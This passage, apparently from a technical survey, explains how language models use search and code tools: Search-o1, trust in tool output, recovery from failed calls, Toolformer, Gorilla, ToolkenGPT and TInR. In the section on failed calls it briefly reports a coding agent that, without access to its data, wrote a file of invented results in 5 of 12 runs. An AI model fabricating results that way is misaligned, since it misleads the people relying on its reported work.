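After a valid call runs, the harness returns all or part of the tool's output. In the call loop described earlier, this result becomes part of the trace and affects every later token, including those in the next query, so a long or irrelevant result can disrupt the reasoning. Ten 1,500-word web pages total roughly 20,000 tokens, more than many entire traces.

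*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) broke down the input of search agents by source. Snippets from search results made up 66% to 85% of it, pages the agents opened 2% to 16%, and the agents' own reasoning 3% to 25%.

In Search-o1, Li and colleagues kept web pages out of the trace partly because redundant text breaks the continuity of the reasoning. They also suspected that reasoning models had lost some of their ability to read long documents, because developers trained them mainly to solve problems.

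### A separate run to read the pages

Reason-in-Documents uses the same frozen model a second time. When the main trace pauses for a search, the harness starts a separate run whose prompt contains the query, the reasoning so far and the text of the pages. The prompt also includes instructions to go through each page, pick out what helps with the query, and write it after the words "Final Information". If nothing helps, the model writes "No helpful information found." The harness inserts only this final part into the main trace.

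Let *R* be the trace up to the search, *s* the query and *D* the pages. The second run writes an analysis *a* and then an extract *e*, with probability

*P*(*a* | *R*, *s*, *D*) · *P*(*e* | *a*, *R*, *s*, *D*).

The main trace continues from *R*, *s* and *e*, so the pages affect it only through a few sentences. But every search requires an extra run, which has to read the whole trace so far as well as the pages.

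The model writes the extract itself, so the extract can contain mistakes that are not on any of the pages. The prompt also instructs it to "continue reasoning for the original question", which encourages it to add conclusions to the facts. That probably explains the false claim in the chemistry trace that the final product has ten carbon atoms. In the tangent problem, the model wrote in the extract that the impractical recursive formula was particularly useful for numbers as large as 2023.

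Contradictions are harder to settle when the main run sees only extracts. In the trace about the two bands, one extract gave Chino, California, as the place where Echosmith formed. The next gave Toluca Lake, Los Angeles, and included a claim that "multiple recent sources" had resolved the confusion. The main run could not check those sources because it never received their text. It searched again and got an extract that reconciled the two accounts, with Chino as the band's home town.

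### The Search-o1 scores

Li and colleagues tested QwQ-32B-Preview in four conditions. The first had no search. In the second, a single search using the question supplied ten documents before the reasoning. In the third, the model searched while reasoning, saw ten snippets per query and could ask to open pages. The fourth was the full method, which retrieved up to ten documents per query and refined them with Reason-in-Documents. They also ran the first three conditions on Qwen2.5-32B, a model of the same size without reasoning training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on five reasoning benchmarks.

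| Model and condition | GPQA | MATH500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ, no search | 58.1 | 83.2 | 82.5 | 53.3 | 33.0 |
| QwQ, one search up front | 58.6 | 84.8 | 82.5 | 50.0 | 24.1 |
| QwQ, searches during reasoning | 61.6 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 56.7 | 26.8 |
| QwQ, searches with refining | 63.6 | 86.4 | 85.0 | 56.7 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5, no search | 45.5 | 75.8 | 57.5 | 23.3 | 22.3 |
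| Qwen2.5, one search up front | 47.5 | 82.6 | 72.5 | 30.0 | 25.9 |
| Qwen2.5, searches during reasoning | 47.0 | 74.8 | 65.0 | 20.0 | 24.1 |

On the 198 GPQA questions, QwQ got 115 right without search and 126 with the full method. The up-front search added one correct answer, searching during the reasoning added six, and refining added four. Seven of the eleven added answers were in chemistry. The last four can't be attributed to refining alone, because the system without it also worked from snippets instead of whole pages.

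Search did not improve results on code. Providing ten documents up front reduced the number of solved problems from 37 to 27 out of 112, and the full method brought it back to 37. Even this recovery is uncertain. The same model without tools scored 41.4% on 112 LiveCodeBench problems in the START experiments, so its baseline differed more between the two papers than refining changed the score.

The scores may also understate the harm that a bad result does, because the evaluation replaced missing answers with ones from runs without search.

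Qwen2.5 gained at most two points on GPQA, and on all five benchmarks it did worse when it searched during its reasoning than with one search up front. Li and colleagues conclude that ordinary models cannot use search effectively on complex problems. The up-front search may have produced large gains in mathematics because the problems come from public competitions, and a search for the text of one may well find its solution.

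The results on six sets of factual questions look different. These are exact-match scores, which count an answer as correct only if its wording matches a reference answer.

| Model and condition | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue | Bamboogle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ, no search | 23.0 | 53.8 | 25.4 | 34.4 | 9.0 | 38.4 | 30.7 |
| QwQ, one search up front | 29.6 | 65.6 | 34.2 | 35.6 | 10.6 | 55.2 | 38.5 |
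| QwQ, searches during reasoning | 33.6 | 62.0 | 43.0 | 58.4 | 13.6 | 52.0 | 43.8 |
| QwQ, searches with refining | 34.0 | 63.4 | 45.2 | 58.0 | 16.6 | 56.0 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5, no search | 22.8 | 52.0 | 25.4 | 29.8 | 8.4 | 49.6 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5, one search up front | 33.4 | 65.8 | 38.6 | 31.6 | 10.4 | 52.0 | 38.6 |
| Qwen2.5, searches during reasoning | 32.4 | 63.0 | 44.6 | 55.4 | 13.0 | 54.4 | 43.8 |

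Here the model without reasoning training gained as much from searching as QwQ did, so the conclusion about ordinary models holds at most for hard reasoning problems. Repeated searching helped most on 2Wiki, whose questions need more than one fact. On TriviaQA, which mostly asks for single facts, one search at the start did slightly better than repeated searching. Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model, averaged 43.0% without search.

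Li and colleagues also compared Search-o1 with human experts on a larger, 546-question GPQA set. QwQ scored 51.8% alone, 54.6% with one search and 57.9% with Search-o1, while physicists, chemists and biologists averaged between 37.2% and 48.9%. Those averages include questions outside each expert's field. On chemistry, the chemists scored 72.6% and Search-o1 scored 40.7%, a gap Li and colleagues call slight.

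### Calculating by hand and rechecking the code

A program's output is usually short, and the typical problem is that reasoning models give it too little weight. In CoRT, Li, Tang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 put off writing code and, even when the code was correct, distrusted its output and redid the arithmetic in its reasoning.

To counter this distrust, they inserted the hint "We don't need to doubt the accuracy of python calculations". They still wanted the model to check whether it had written the right program, since Python rarely makes arithmetic errors but a faulty program can still calculate the wrong thing.

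For a frozen model, the evidence on length comes from the problem about two solids, where this hint accounted for part of the reduction. The broader figures come from models that the team trained on hinted traces. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on 30 of these traces used about 30% fewer tokens at similar accuracy. A version with further training scored 76.7% on AIME 2024 with about 7,000 tokens per problem, while QwQ-32B scored 79.5% with about 14,000.

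Models also get answers wrong by ignoring correct tool output. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, examined more than 32,000 solutions by models trained to run code. In 40% to 60% of the wrong solutions, the reasoning contradicted the code's output, and in over half of these conflicts the model kept its own result. In every combination of four models and four question sets, the model ignored correct output in at least 15% of the errors. For example, one problem asked for the square of the smallest distance from the origin to the curve *y* = ½*x*² − 9. The code correctly returned 17, but the model answered 18.

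Their remedy leaves the weights alone. The harness pauses after each code block and computes a confidence score,

*C* = (*p*₁ · *p*₂ · … · *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of the most likely token at position *i* of the block. If *C* reaches a threshold, the harness inserts a sentence telling the model to accept the result and answer. Otherwise it inserts one telling the model to use the result to rethink its reasoning and its code. Average accuracy over five sets of mathematics problems rose by 4.1 to 7.5 points for the eight models tested. Four of them also had their tokens counted, and used 5% to 11% fewer.

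The score measures how predictable the code was, and a fluent program for the wrong equation can be very predictable. A single doubtful token also lowers the score only slightly. If 49 tokens in a block of 50 have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.2 (invented figures), *C* is still about 0.96.

### Accepting a wrong result

With factual lookups, small models make the opposite mistake. In *MemToC*, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) asked models 542 factual questions without a tool, then again with a tool result that the researchers had made correct or incorrect. When their own answer had been right and the tool was wrong, the four instruction-tuned models, with 7 to 9 billion weights, kept the right answer in only 6.5% to 17.1% of cases. They followed a correct tool in 86.0% to 93.1% of the cases where they had been wrong. Two annotators read 120 responses that followed a wrong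 result and found none that mentioned the disagreement.

The difference from the code experiments may come from whether the input contains the model's own answer. In *MemToC*, the model gave its answer in a separate run, so nothing in the text competed with the tool's result. A model that has calculated for several pages has its own result in the input, often several times. The two studies also differ in models and subject, so this explanation needs a direct test, such as having a model reason to an answer before it sees a false search result.

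Warnings in the prompt have side effects. Telling Llama-3.1-8B that the tool might be unreliable raised the share of right answers it kept by 13 percentage points, but it followed correct results 7 points less often. It also declined to answer 61 points less often after an explicit tool error. Telling it to abstain and report the disagreement cut its use of correct results from 88% to 24%.

Other systems sometimes override bad documents. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) replaced the search engine of 12 systems with a generator that produced untrustworthy, irrelevant or false documents at controlled rates. When every document was false, the systems still answered many HotpotQA questions correctly from their models' memory. However, several open-weight agents answered confidently from sources with obvious warning signs, such as the address of a known fake news site.

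### Failed calls

When a tool call fails, the model should repeat it if the connection dropped, change it if an input was invalid, and stop if it lacks permission. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) found that open models often do none of these things when the error arrives as an ordinary tool result. After a temporary failure, five of six models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases.

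Models did much better when the harness restated the error as a note in the user's message, but the position of the note mattered. When the harness deleted the failed call and added the note to the earlier request, Llama-3.1-8B kept calling tools after errors that no retry could fix. Adding "Do not call any tool again" did not stop it in any of 60 cases. When the harness instead kept the failed call and put the note in a new user message after it, the model stopped in 59 of 60 cases.

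The notes include advice such as "Retrying the same call is expected to succeed", so these scores show whether a model follows advice but are little evidence of whether it can diagnose an error. In practice, the harness has to make the diagnosis. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of failing tools, the harness's rules gave the right advice for only 29.8% of the explicit errors, yet success on those errors rose by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion weights and 10.5 points for larger ones. A second benchmark showed no gain. In a small test, a coding agent that lacked access to its data reported the problem in all 12 runs with the notes. Without them, it reported the problem in 7 runs and wrote a file of invented results in 5.

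A harness like Search-o1's inserts results into the middle of the trace, where there is no user message to hold such a note. Woo and colleagues did not test this setup.

Larger models also struggle with diagnosis. In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 1,106 tasks in which tools failed, changed their formats or contradicted each other. Every task could still be solved. The best model solved 51.3% and GPT-5.4 solved 45.3%. After the first failure, the models called the same tool again, with the same or changed inputs, in 44% to 76% of cases.

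On 200 of the tasks, five models scored 35 to 50 points lower with faulty tools than with working ones. When a model failed, telling it what was wrong with the tools recovered 25.5 to 35.5 points, while ten more rounds without that information recovered only 3.5 to 11.5. Both ranges overstate the recovery to expect in real use, where nobody marks the first answer as wrong before the model tries again.

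Retrying a tool call can do damage, since a payment may go through even though the reply times out, and a retry could then repeat it. Services guard against this with an idempotency key, a code that identifies a repeated request so that it takes effect only once. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) offered GPT-5.6 Luna the valid key alongside a spare one. Luna used the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the spare was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". The other two GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time.

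### Repeated searches

A search can also succeed but return results the model has already seen. *ITER* (2026) analysed 26,482 runs of a search agent that received ten results per query. All ten were new on the first search, but on average only 7.6 were new on the second, 6.6 on the third and 3.9 from the eighth on.

The queries are part of the cause. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) reports that models often repeat a search with small changes in wording, or broaden it without addressing what the last one missed. Claude, for instance, followed a query for the release year of "Desertion" with one that added "book film movie 2024 2023 2022 2021". Exact or near-exact repetition is rarer. In the study of long searches, gpt-oss-120b repeated nearly the same query on 5.0% of its moves, and five other agents did so on at most 1.5%. Such repetition was the clearest behavioural sign of failure, though this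 correlation rests on only six agents. A harness can compare each query and result with earlier ones, leave out documents it has already returned, and tell the model that it has left them out.

In *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-Training to Obtain Them*, Jin, Paladugu and Xiong (2025) compared successful runs by Gemini 2.5 Flash with failed runs by the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B on the same 500 questions. They identified four habits of good searchers: checking a fact in several sources, weighing the authority of sources that conflict, changing strategy after poor results, and correcting earlier mistakes. Comparing a strong model with a weak one can't separate these habits from general ability.

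Jin and colleagues' data from Gemini alone are more informative. On web research tasks, 40.0% of randomly chosen runs ended in a correct answer, compared with 49.8% of runs that showed all four habits. Gemini checked several sources in 85.7% of the correct runs and 71.7% of the random ones. It corrected an earlier mistake in 28.0% of the correct runs and 36.2% of the random ones, probably because the correct runs contained fewer mistakes.

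## How Toolformer, Gorilla and learned tool tokens work

The methods described so far use models that have not been trained to call tools. In 2023, three teams tried training instead, each for a different part of tool calling. Toolformer learns where in a text a call would help. Gorilla learns to write calls to more than a thousand APIs. ToolkenGPT keeps the model frozen and learns one new vocabulary entry per tool. The models are long obsolete, so the scores are only of historical interest, but TInR, a 2026 system, still gives every tool its own vocabulary entry.

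### How Toolformer makes its own training data

Schick and colleagues wanted many thousands of examples of useful tool calls without paying people to write them. They took ordinary web text and had GPT-J add the calls:

1. GPT-J receives a text with the prompt of worked examples described earlier, and the program computes the probability of opening a call at each position. For most tools, it keeps up to five positions where that probability is above 5%, and GPT-J writes up to five calls for each.
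2. The program runs every call.
3. A filter keeps a call only if its result makes the next few words of the text easier to predict.
4. The program inserts the surviving calls and their results into the text, and the team fine-tunes GPT-J on it.

Toolformer keeps GPT-J frozen until the last step, so its training data start as text the model generates from a prompt. Toolformer marks tool calls with ordinary text to avoid changing GPT-J's vocabulary. An opening bracket starts a call, an arrow comes before the result, and a closing bracket ends the call.

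Unlike a model writing new text, the annotating model has the whole text in its prompt, including the words that the tool is supposed to supply. GPT-J could therefore insert a call to translate a phrase that only appeared later in the text, so the team removed such calls from the training data.

Toolformer also used hand-written rules to limit where calls could appear. For the calculator, it considered only texts with several numbers or a phrase such as "equal to" before a number. For the calendar, it used only pages whose web address contained a date, and treated that date as "today".

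### The filter, with an example

The filter needs a measure of how well GPT-J predicts the text after a possible call. Let *x*₁ to *xₙ* be the tokens of the text, *i* the position of the call, and *z* some extra text placed in front. The loss is

*L*(*z*) = −∑ⱼ₌ᵢⁿ *w*ⱼ₋ᵢ · ln *p*(*xⱼ* | *z*, *x*₁, …, *xⱼ*₋₁).

Toolformer's loss is low when the model gives high probabilities to the words that come next. The weights *w* fall from 1/3 for the first token after the call to 1/15 for the fifth and are zero after that, so a result can lower the loss only by helping the model predict those five tokens.

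The program computes the loss with nothing in front, with the call alone, and with the call and its result. It keeps the call if

min[*L*(nothing), *L*(call)] − *L*(call and result) ≥ τ.

The threshold τ is 1.0 for most tools and 0.5 for the calculator and the translator, which had fewer surviving calls. The extra text goes at the start because GPT-J has not yet been trained on calls in the middle of sentences, so a call there would disturb its predictions.

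One of the published texts contains a call to a question-answering tool for the length of the Nile, just before the words "6,853 kilometers". The probabilities and token splits below are invented.

| Next token | Weight | No call | Call without result | Call with result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| , | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 853 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| kilometers | 0.13 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
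| , | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| **Loss** | | **1.83** | **1.69** | **0.15** |

The better of the two losses without a result is 1.69, and the result lowers it to 0.15. The difference of 1.54 is above the threshold, so the call stays. (The real call scored 2.08.)

Including the call without its result avoids crediting the tool for information already in the question. If GPT-J had written "Is the Nile 6,853 kilometers long?", the question alone would have made the number easy to predict, and the difference would have been small.

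The filter can reject useful calls and accept useless ones. A calendar call that helpfully placed a page in April, just before the words "Easter Egg Hunt", scored only 0.33 and would fail. A Wikipedia search for "Fast train success", which returned an irrelevant passage about a pop song, scored 0.92 and narrowly missed the threshold. Lowering τ to 0.5 would raise the number of Wikipedia examples from about 61,000 to 207,000, but would also admit calls like that search. The calculator and the translator yielded the fewest examples, with more than a million documents giving only a few thousand useful calculator calls.

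A harness cannot run this filter during a live task, because the filter compares predictions with text that somebody has already written. The harness could only apply the filter afterwards, for example to choose good prompt demonstrations from finished texts.

### When Toolformer starts a call

After fine-tuning, Toolformer runs in a loop like Search-o1's. The arrow stops the model, and the program inserts the result and the closing bracket.

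Toolformer starts a tool call whenever the opening bracket is among the *k* most likely next tokens, with *k* set to 10, whereas a program that always chose the most likely token would start one only when the bracket ranked first. For example, if "the" had a probability of 0.40 and the bracket ranked eighth with a probability of 0.01 (invented figures), Toolformer would still start a call. It also makes at most one call per input, so that it cannot keep calling tools without writing an answer.

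Toolformer reports results for several values of *k* on T-REx, a set of statements with a missing fact, and on WebQuestions, a set of factual questions. With *k* = 0, the program blocks all tool calls.

| *k* | T-REx: share with a call | T-REx: accuracy | WebQuestions: share with a call | WebQuestions: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 34.9% | 0% | 18.9% |
| 1 | 40.3% | 47.8% | 8.5% | 19.3% |
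| 3 | 82.8% | 52.9% | 99.3% | 26.3% |
| 10 | 98.1% | 53.5% | 100% | 26.3% |

At *k* = 1, the model tended to call a tool on the T-REx statements it was less likely to complete correctly alone. It was right on 44.3% of the statements where it made no call. Its average with calls blocked was 34.9%, which implies that it would have been right on only about 21% of the others without a tool. With the tool, it got 53.0% of them right. At *k* = 10, the model called a tool on almost every statement, so this selectivity disappeared. That works well on a benchmark where every question suits a tool and calls are free, but it might not in an application with a paid search engine.

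### What Toolformer gained

Toolformer mainly compares its fine-tuned model with unmodified GPT-J and with GPT-3, which has about 25 times as many weights. Blocking the model's tool calls shows how much of the gain came from fine-tuning alone.

| Test | GPT-J | Toolformer, calls blocked | Toolformer | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx (missing facts) | 31.9% | 34.9% | 53.5% | 39.8% |
| ASDiv (arithmetic word problems) | 7.5% | 14.8% | 40.4% | 14.0% |
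| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 5.2% | 6.3% | 29.4% | 10.0% |
| WebQuestions | 18.5% | 18.9% | 26.3% | 29.0% |
| TriviaQA | 43.9% | 46.7% | 48.8% | 65.9% |
| DateSet (questions about dates) | 3.9% | 5.9% | 27.3% | 0.8% |

The calculator helped most, and Toolformer used it for 97.9% of problems on the arithmetic tests. Much of the gain on T-REx came from the question-answering tool, a separate language model that looks up facts before answering. The team disabled that tool for the question-answering tests, where Toolformer relied on a simple Wikipedia search and scored below GPT-3.

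Toolformer did worse than unmodified GPT-J on the translation test, which asked questions in German about an English paragraph. It scored 13.5% and GPT-J scored 16.5%, because further training on mostly English web text had made the model worse at German. Among models smaller than GPT-J, tools began to help clearly only at about 775 million weights.

Toolformer cannot use one tool's output as another's input. Its training calls were generated independently, so the training data contained no chained calls, and it is limited to one call anyway. This hurt its performance on TempLAMA, whose questions concern facts that change with time. The sensible approach is to get the date from the calendar tool and then look up who holds a position on that date, but Toolformer used the calendar for only 0.2% of the questions.

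### What Gorilla learns from documentation

Toolformer learned where to use five tools. *Gorilla* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers 1,645 tools and concentrates on writing the right call. Each call is a line of Python that loads a machine-learning model from the public collections Torch Hub, TensorFlow Hub or Hugging Face. A correct call names a real model that does what the user wants.

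To build their data set, APIBench, the team turned each model's web page into a structured record of its purpose, inputs and a sample of code. They then gave GPT-4 the record with three worked examples, and asked it to invent requests that the listed model would satisfy, without naming that model. They generated ten requests per call. People wrote only 18 examples in all.

Gorilla fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an early open-weight model, in two ways. One version was trained only on requests and their correct answers. The other was also given the right documentation during training, after the words "Use this API documentation for reference". This second version was meant to follow the documentation, so that a developer could change the documentation later without retraining the model.

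Patil and colleagues check a call by comparing its structure with those of known calls. Running the code would not settle whether an answer is right, since dozens of models can classify an image. A parser turns the generated code into a syntax tree, with the function as the root and its inputs as the branches. The checker then looks for a match among the trees of the known calls. For a Torch Hub call, it compares the function, the repository and the name of the requested model, and ignores optional inputs.

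A call can be correct, name a real entry that is wrong for the request, or match nothing in the collection. Patil and colleagues count the last kind as a hallucination, meaning an invented tool. GPT-4, for instance, sometimes gave the name of an unrelated GitHub repository or the placeholder "your_model_name" where a Hugging Face model belonged.

The Gorilla paper's definition of an invented call needs a complete list of real calls. Its Hugging Face list included only 925 of about 204,000 models, so a call to a real model outside the list would look invented. The paper therefore checked only whether the other systems named the right category of task, an easier test than Gorilla faced.

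### Gorilla against prompted GPT-4

The table gives the percentage of correct calls, then the percentage of invented ones. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 are the March 2023 versions.

| Model and input | Torch Hub | Hugging Face | TensorFlow Hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, request only | 38.7 / 36.6 | 19.8 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 78.7 |
| GPT-3.5, request only | 48.4 / 18.8 | 16.8 / 35.7 | 41.8 / 47.9 |
| Gorilla, request only | 59.1 / 7.0 | 71.7 / 11.0 | 83.8 / 5.4 |
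| GPT-4, with the right documentation | 66.1 / 0.5 | 85.1 / 10.6 | 55.9 / 38.0 |
| GPT-3.5, with the right documentation | 66.3 / 1.6 | 89.7 / 6.6 | 95.0 / 0.3 |
| Gorilla, with the right documentation | 67.2 / 0 | 91.3 / 7.1 | 94.2 / 1.9 |

Gorilla is far ahead when the input contains only the request. But the test requests came from the same pool of request-and-call pairs as its training data, so Gorilla could memorize these collections during fine-tuning, while the prompted models had to recall them from general training. When the prompt includes the right page, GPT-3.5 is within two points of Gorilla on all three collections. Most of what the fine-tuning added was knowledge that a developer could also put in the prompt, if a search program finds the right page.

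That condition was hard to meet in 2023. When an old keyword search chose the page, Gorilla answered 17.0% of the Hugging Face questions correctly and GPT-3.5 answered 17.3%. Both mostly wrote a valid call to the wrong model, presumably the one on the page they had received.

Training with documentation also made Gorilla dependent on it. Without a documentation page, the version trained this way got no calls right on any collection and made up nearly all of them. It had always received the correct page in training, so it could succeed by copying from that page. For the version trained without documentation, adding a page chosen by keyword search cut accuracy on Hugging Face from 71.7% to 11.3%.

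The Gorilla paper supports its claim that the model can follow updated documentation with examples. In one, the researchers edited an image model's page to name a larger network, and Gorilla's call changed to match. The paper does not report how often this works.

Gorilla hardly learns when to call a tool, because its training data has no questions it should answer directly and no requests that the listed models can't satisfy. Its low rate of invented calls therefore applies only to requests that have a right answer in the collection. In their comparison of benchmarks for When2Tool, Sun and colleagues classify both the Toolformer and the Gorilla evaluations as not testing the decision to call. Toolformer does learn something about that decision, but its evaluation uses tasks where a tool was expected to help. Some of Gorilla's researchers later built the Berkeley leaderboard, which does include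 requests with no suitable function.

### One new token per tool

Toolformer and Gorilla change all of a model's weights, while *ToolkenGPT* (Hao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) keeps the existing weights fixed and adds a few new parameters at the end of the network.

A language model finishes each step with a hidden state *h*. It also has a list of numbers of the same length for every token in its vocabulary, called an embedding. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives the token's logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. ToolkenGPT adds one embedding per tool:

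*P*(next token) = softmax([*W*ᵥ ; *W*ₜ] · *h*)

*W*ᵥ holds the embeddings of the ordinary tokens and stays fixed. *W*ₜ holds the embeddings of the tool tokens, which Hao and colleagues call "toolkens", and is the only part they train. LLaMA-7B has hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so 13 tools require 53,248 trained parameters, compared with about seven billion in the model.

The training texts mark where a tool would have supplied a value. In "the area is 256 square feet", the token for the squaring tool replaces the first digit of 256. Training skips the remaining digits because the tool will write them. All the other words stay as targets, which teaches the new embeddings where a call does not belong.

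In its simplest form, each training step changes a tool's embedding by

η · (*t* − *P*) · *h*,

where η is a small constant, *P* is the probability the model currently gives the tool, and *t* is 1 if the call belongs at this point and 0 if a word does. The embedding moves towards the hidden states that should lead to a call and away from those that wrongly did. This is close to how the When2Tool probe learns from hidden states, except that a toolken competes with every word at every step. It has the same weakness, since it can only use differences that the frozen model's hidden states already contain.

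When the model picks a toolken, the program switches to "tool mode". It copies the text so far into a second prompt with four demonstrations of that tool, and the frozen model writes the arguments (the inputs of the call). The program runs the tool, inserts the result into the original text and continues. ToolkenGPT therefore learns when to call a tool and which one to call, but still gets the arguments by prompting.

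### How far the new tokens help

Hao and colleagues compared learned tool tokens with a ReAct-style prompt on LLaMA-33B, using two benchmarks. GSM8K-XL has school math problems with enlarged numbers and four arithmetic tools. FuncQA has harder calculations and 13 tools.

| Method | GSM8K-XL | FuncQA, one step | FuncQA, several steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct-style prompt | 32% | 57% | 6% |
| The same prompt, with tool mode for the arguments | not tested | 60% | 7% |
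| ToolkenGPT | 33% | 73% | 15% |

Training the embeddings gained almost nothing with four tools but helped with 13. The middle row shows that most of that improvement came from the embeddings, not from the better prompt for arguments. The test sets are small, though, and the gain is about eleven of 68 one-step questions and about five of the 60 others. The ReAct prompt also listed all 13 tools but demonstrated only a few.

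The advantage should grow with the number of tools, because a toolken takes no room in the prompt. Hao and colleagues tested up to 234 database queries as tools. Their model accepted only 2,048 tokens of input, enough to demonstrate about 30 of the tools. Current models accept far more input, but long lists of tools still make them choose worse.

The quality of the examples affected accuracy. In a test with 30 of these queries, 40 real examples per tool gave 95% accuracy, while 40 written by ChatGPT gave 52%.

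Training the embeddings for LLaMA-7B took two minutes on one consumer graphics card. LoRA, a common form of light fine-tuning that adds small trainable matrices inside the network, took 40 minutes on eight data-centre cards, but it scored somewhat higher on one-step questions, 62% against 55%.

Embeddings can also capture rules that a tool's name doesn't make clear. In a simulated household, the action "sit" means to sit *on* something, and the simulator doesn't allow sitting on a desk. Given the instruction "sit at desk", prompted models tried to make the character sit on the desk, while ToolkenGPT had learned from successful plans to choose the chair. A sentence of documentation might have taught the prompted models the same rule, but their prompts did not include one.

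### Too many calls and unknown tools

Later work found two main weaknesses. The first is that ToolkenGPT calls tools too often, as Yakovlev, Nikolenko and Bout (2024) report in *Toolken+*. In one of their examples, Haley is 26 and Geb is 10 years younger than half Haley's age. The model correctly divides 26 by 2, then writes "So Geb is" and immediately calls the addition tool, which gives 23 instead of 3. It calls the tool before writing the words that would have indicated which tool to use.

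They address this by adding a second set of embeddings, trained on the first set's mistakes, with an extra entry for "reject". When the model picks a toolken, the second set scores the choice again. If "reject" scores highest, the program takes the next word from the original frozen model. In the example, the model then writes "10 less than that, which means he is", calls subtraction and gets 3.

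The improvement on school mathematics was small, for example from 16.9% to 18.8% with Vicuna-7B. Yakovlev and colleagues write that both kinds of learned token beat a plain prompt with four examples, but this is false for two of the four models in their results. With Llama2-13B-chat, the plain prompt scored 10.3%, ToolkenGPT 8.8% and the version with "reject" 9.6%.

The other weakness is that each new tool needs its own embedding, which has to be trained on examples. *Chain-of-Tools* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested selection among 1,836 tools, 837 of which were not in the training data. ToolkenGPT chose correctly for 23.8% of the questions on tools in the training data and for none of the questions on the other tools, because their embeddings had not been trained.

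Their own system also keeps the model frozen and trains small modules that read its hidden states. One module decides at each token whether to call a tool. Another compares the current text with every tool's description and picks the closest match, so it can choose tools that were not in its training data. The system scored 35.1% on known tools and 10.4% on unknown ones, which is far from usable. The base model was LLaMA2-7B, which was small and already dated.

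A less resource-intensive improvement is to choose a better starting point for each new embedding. *Re-Initialization Token Learning for Tool-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) averages the embeddings of ordinary words connected with the tool, starts training from that average, and keeps the result close to it. Using one token per tool has become a standard design. *ToolWeaver* (2026) lists it as a widely used baseline, alongside methods that write each tool as a fixed-length number or as a path through a tree of categories.

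### TInR and tools learned by heart

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TInR*, keep the one token per tool and give up the frozen model. They train all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B in three phases, so that it can reason about several thousand tools without having their descriptions in its prompt:

1. The model learns each tool in both directions. Given the documentation, it must produce the tool's token, and given the token, it must reproduce the documentation. It also practises going from a user's request straight to the right call.
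2. It imitates worked solutions. A larger reasoning model, Qwen3-14B, wrote these with the documentation in view. The team kept only the correct ones and replaced the tools' names with their tokens.
3. It improves by reinforcement learning. The reward has one point for the right format, up to one for the right tools and up to one for the right arguments.

The last two parts of the reward measure overlap, the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items. If the right tools are A and B and the model calls A and C, one of the three distinct tools is shared, so the model gets 1/3 for tools. If its arguments for A are all correct and its arguments for C have nothing in common with the correct ones for B, it gets 1/2 for arguments. With the format point, the total is about 1.83 out of 3.

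In use, the model first reasons and lists the tokens of the tools it wants. The program then returns the documentation for those tools, and the model writes the arguments. Xu and colleagues describe the system as needing no external documentation, but this is true only of choosing the tool. When they made the model write complete calls in one step, without the returned documentation, the share of fully correct calls fell from 61.3% to 43.4%. Reinforcement learning, by comparison, accounted for less than two percentage points.

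The table gives the share of requests with fully correct calls. ToolGen is an earlier system that also uses tool tokens. The Qwen3-8B row is closest to prompt-only tool calling because it uses a reasoning model that reads tool descriptions found by a search program.

| Method | Tools in the training requests | Other tools | Berkeley test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with retrieved descriptions | 58.4% | 48.5% | 17.5% |
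| ToolGen | 71.9% | 55.9% | 22.0% |
| TInR | 74.1% | 57.2% | 26.0% |

The "other tools" were absent from the training requests, but the model still had to learn a token for each, and the team generated artificial requests for tools that had none. So the middle column does not show how the model handles a tool added without further training. Xu and colleagues concede that large changes may require more training. In one test, a model trained on one half of the tasks got 15.5% right on the other half. After further training that included the new tools, it got about 60% and lost only two points on the old ones. Small changes did less harm, with correct calls falling from 61.3% to 58.3% when the team had GPT-5 reword the names and descriptions of tools and their inputs.

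Speed is the clearest benefit. TInR handled about nine requests a minute regardless of the number of tools. A comparison model that reads every tool description in its prompt handled two to five requests a minute with 200 to 500 tools, but it was faster than TInR with fewer than about 100.

Like Gorilla, TInR gets little training in answering without tools. Its reward compares the model's calls with a reference set and gives no credit for a good direct answer. The table below lists what each method trains and what it leaves to the prompt.

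| Method | What training changes | When to call | Which tool | Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, as in Search-o1 | Nothing | Prompt | Prompt | Prompt |
| Toolformer | All weights | Learned from the filter, then mostly overridden by the *k* = 10 rule | Learned, for five tools | Learned |
| Gorilla | All weights | Hardly learned | Learned, or copied from documentation | Learned, or copied from documentation |
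| ToolkenGPT | One embedding per tool | Learned, with too many calls | Learned | Prompt |
| Toolken+ | A second set of embeddings, with "reject" | Learned, with fewer unneeded calls | Learned, with documentation for the top candidates | Prompt |
| Chain-of-Tools | Small modules beside the frozen model | Learned | Learned, and can extend to new tools | Prompt |
| TInR | All weights and one token per tool | Hardly learned | Learned | Learned, with documentation returned first |

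## Prompting compared with training in measured results

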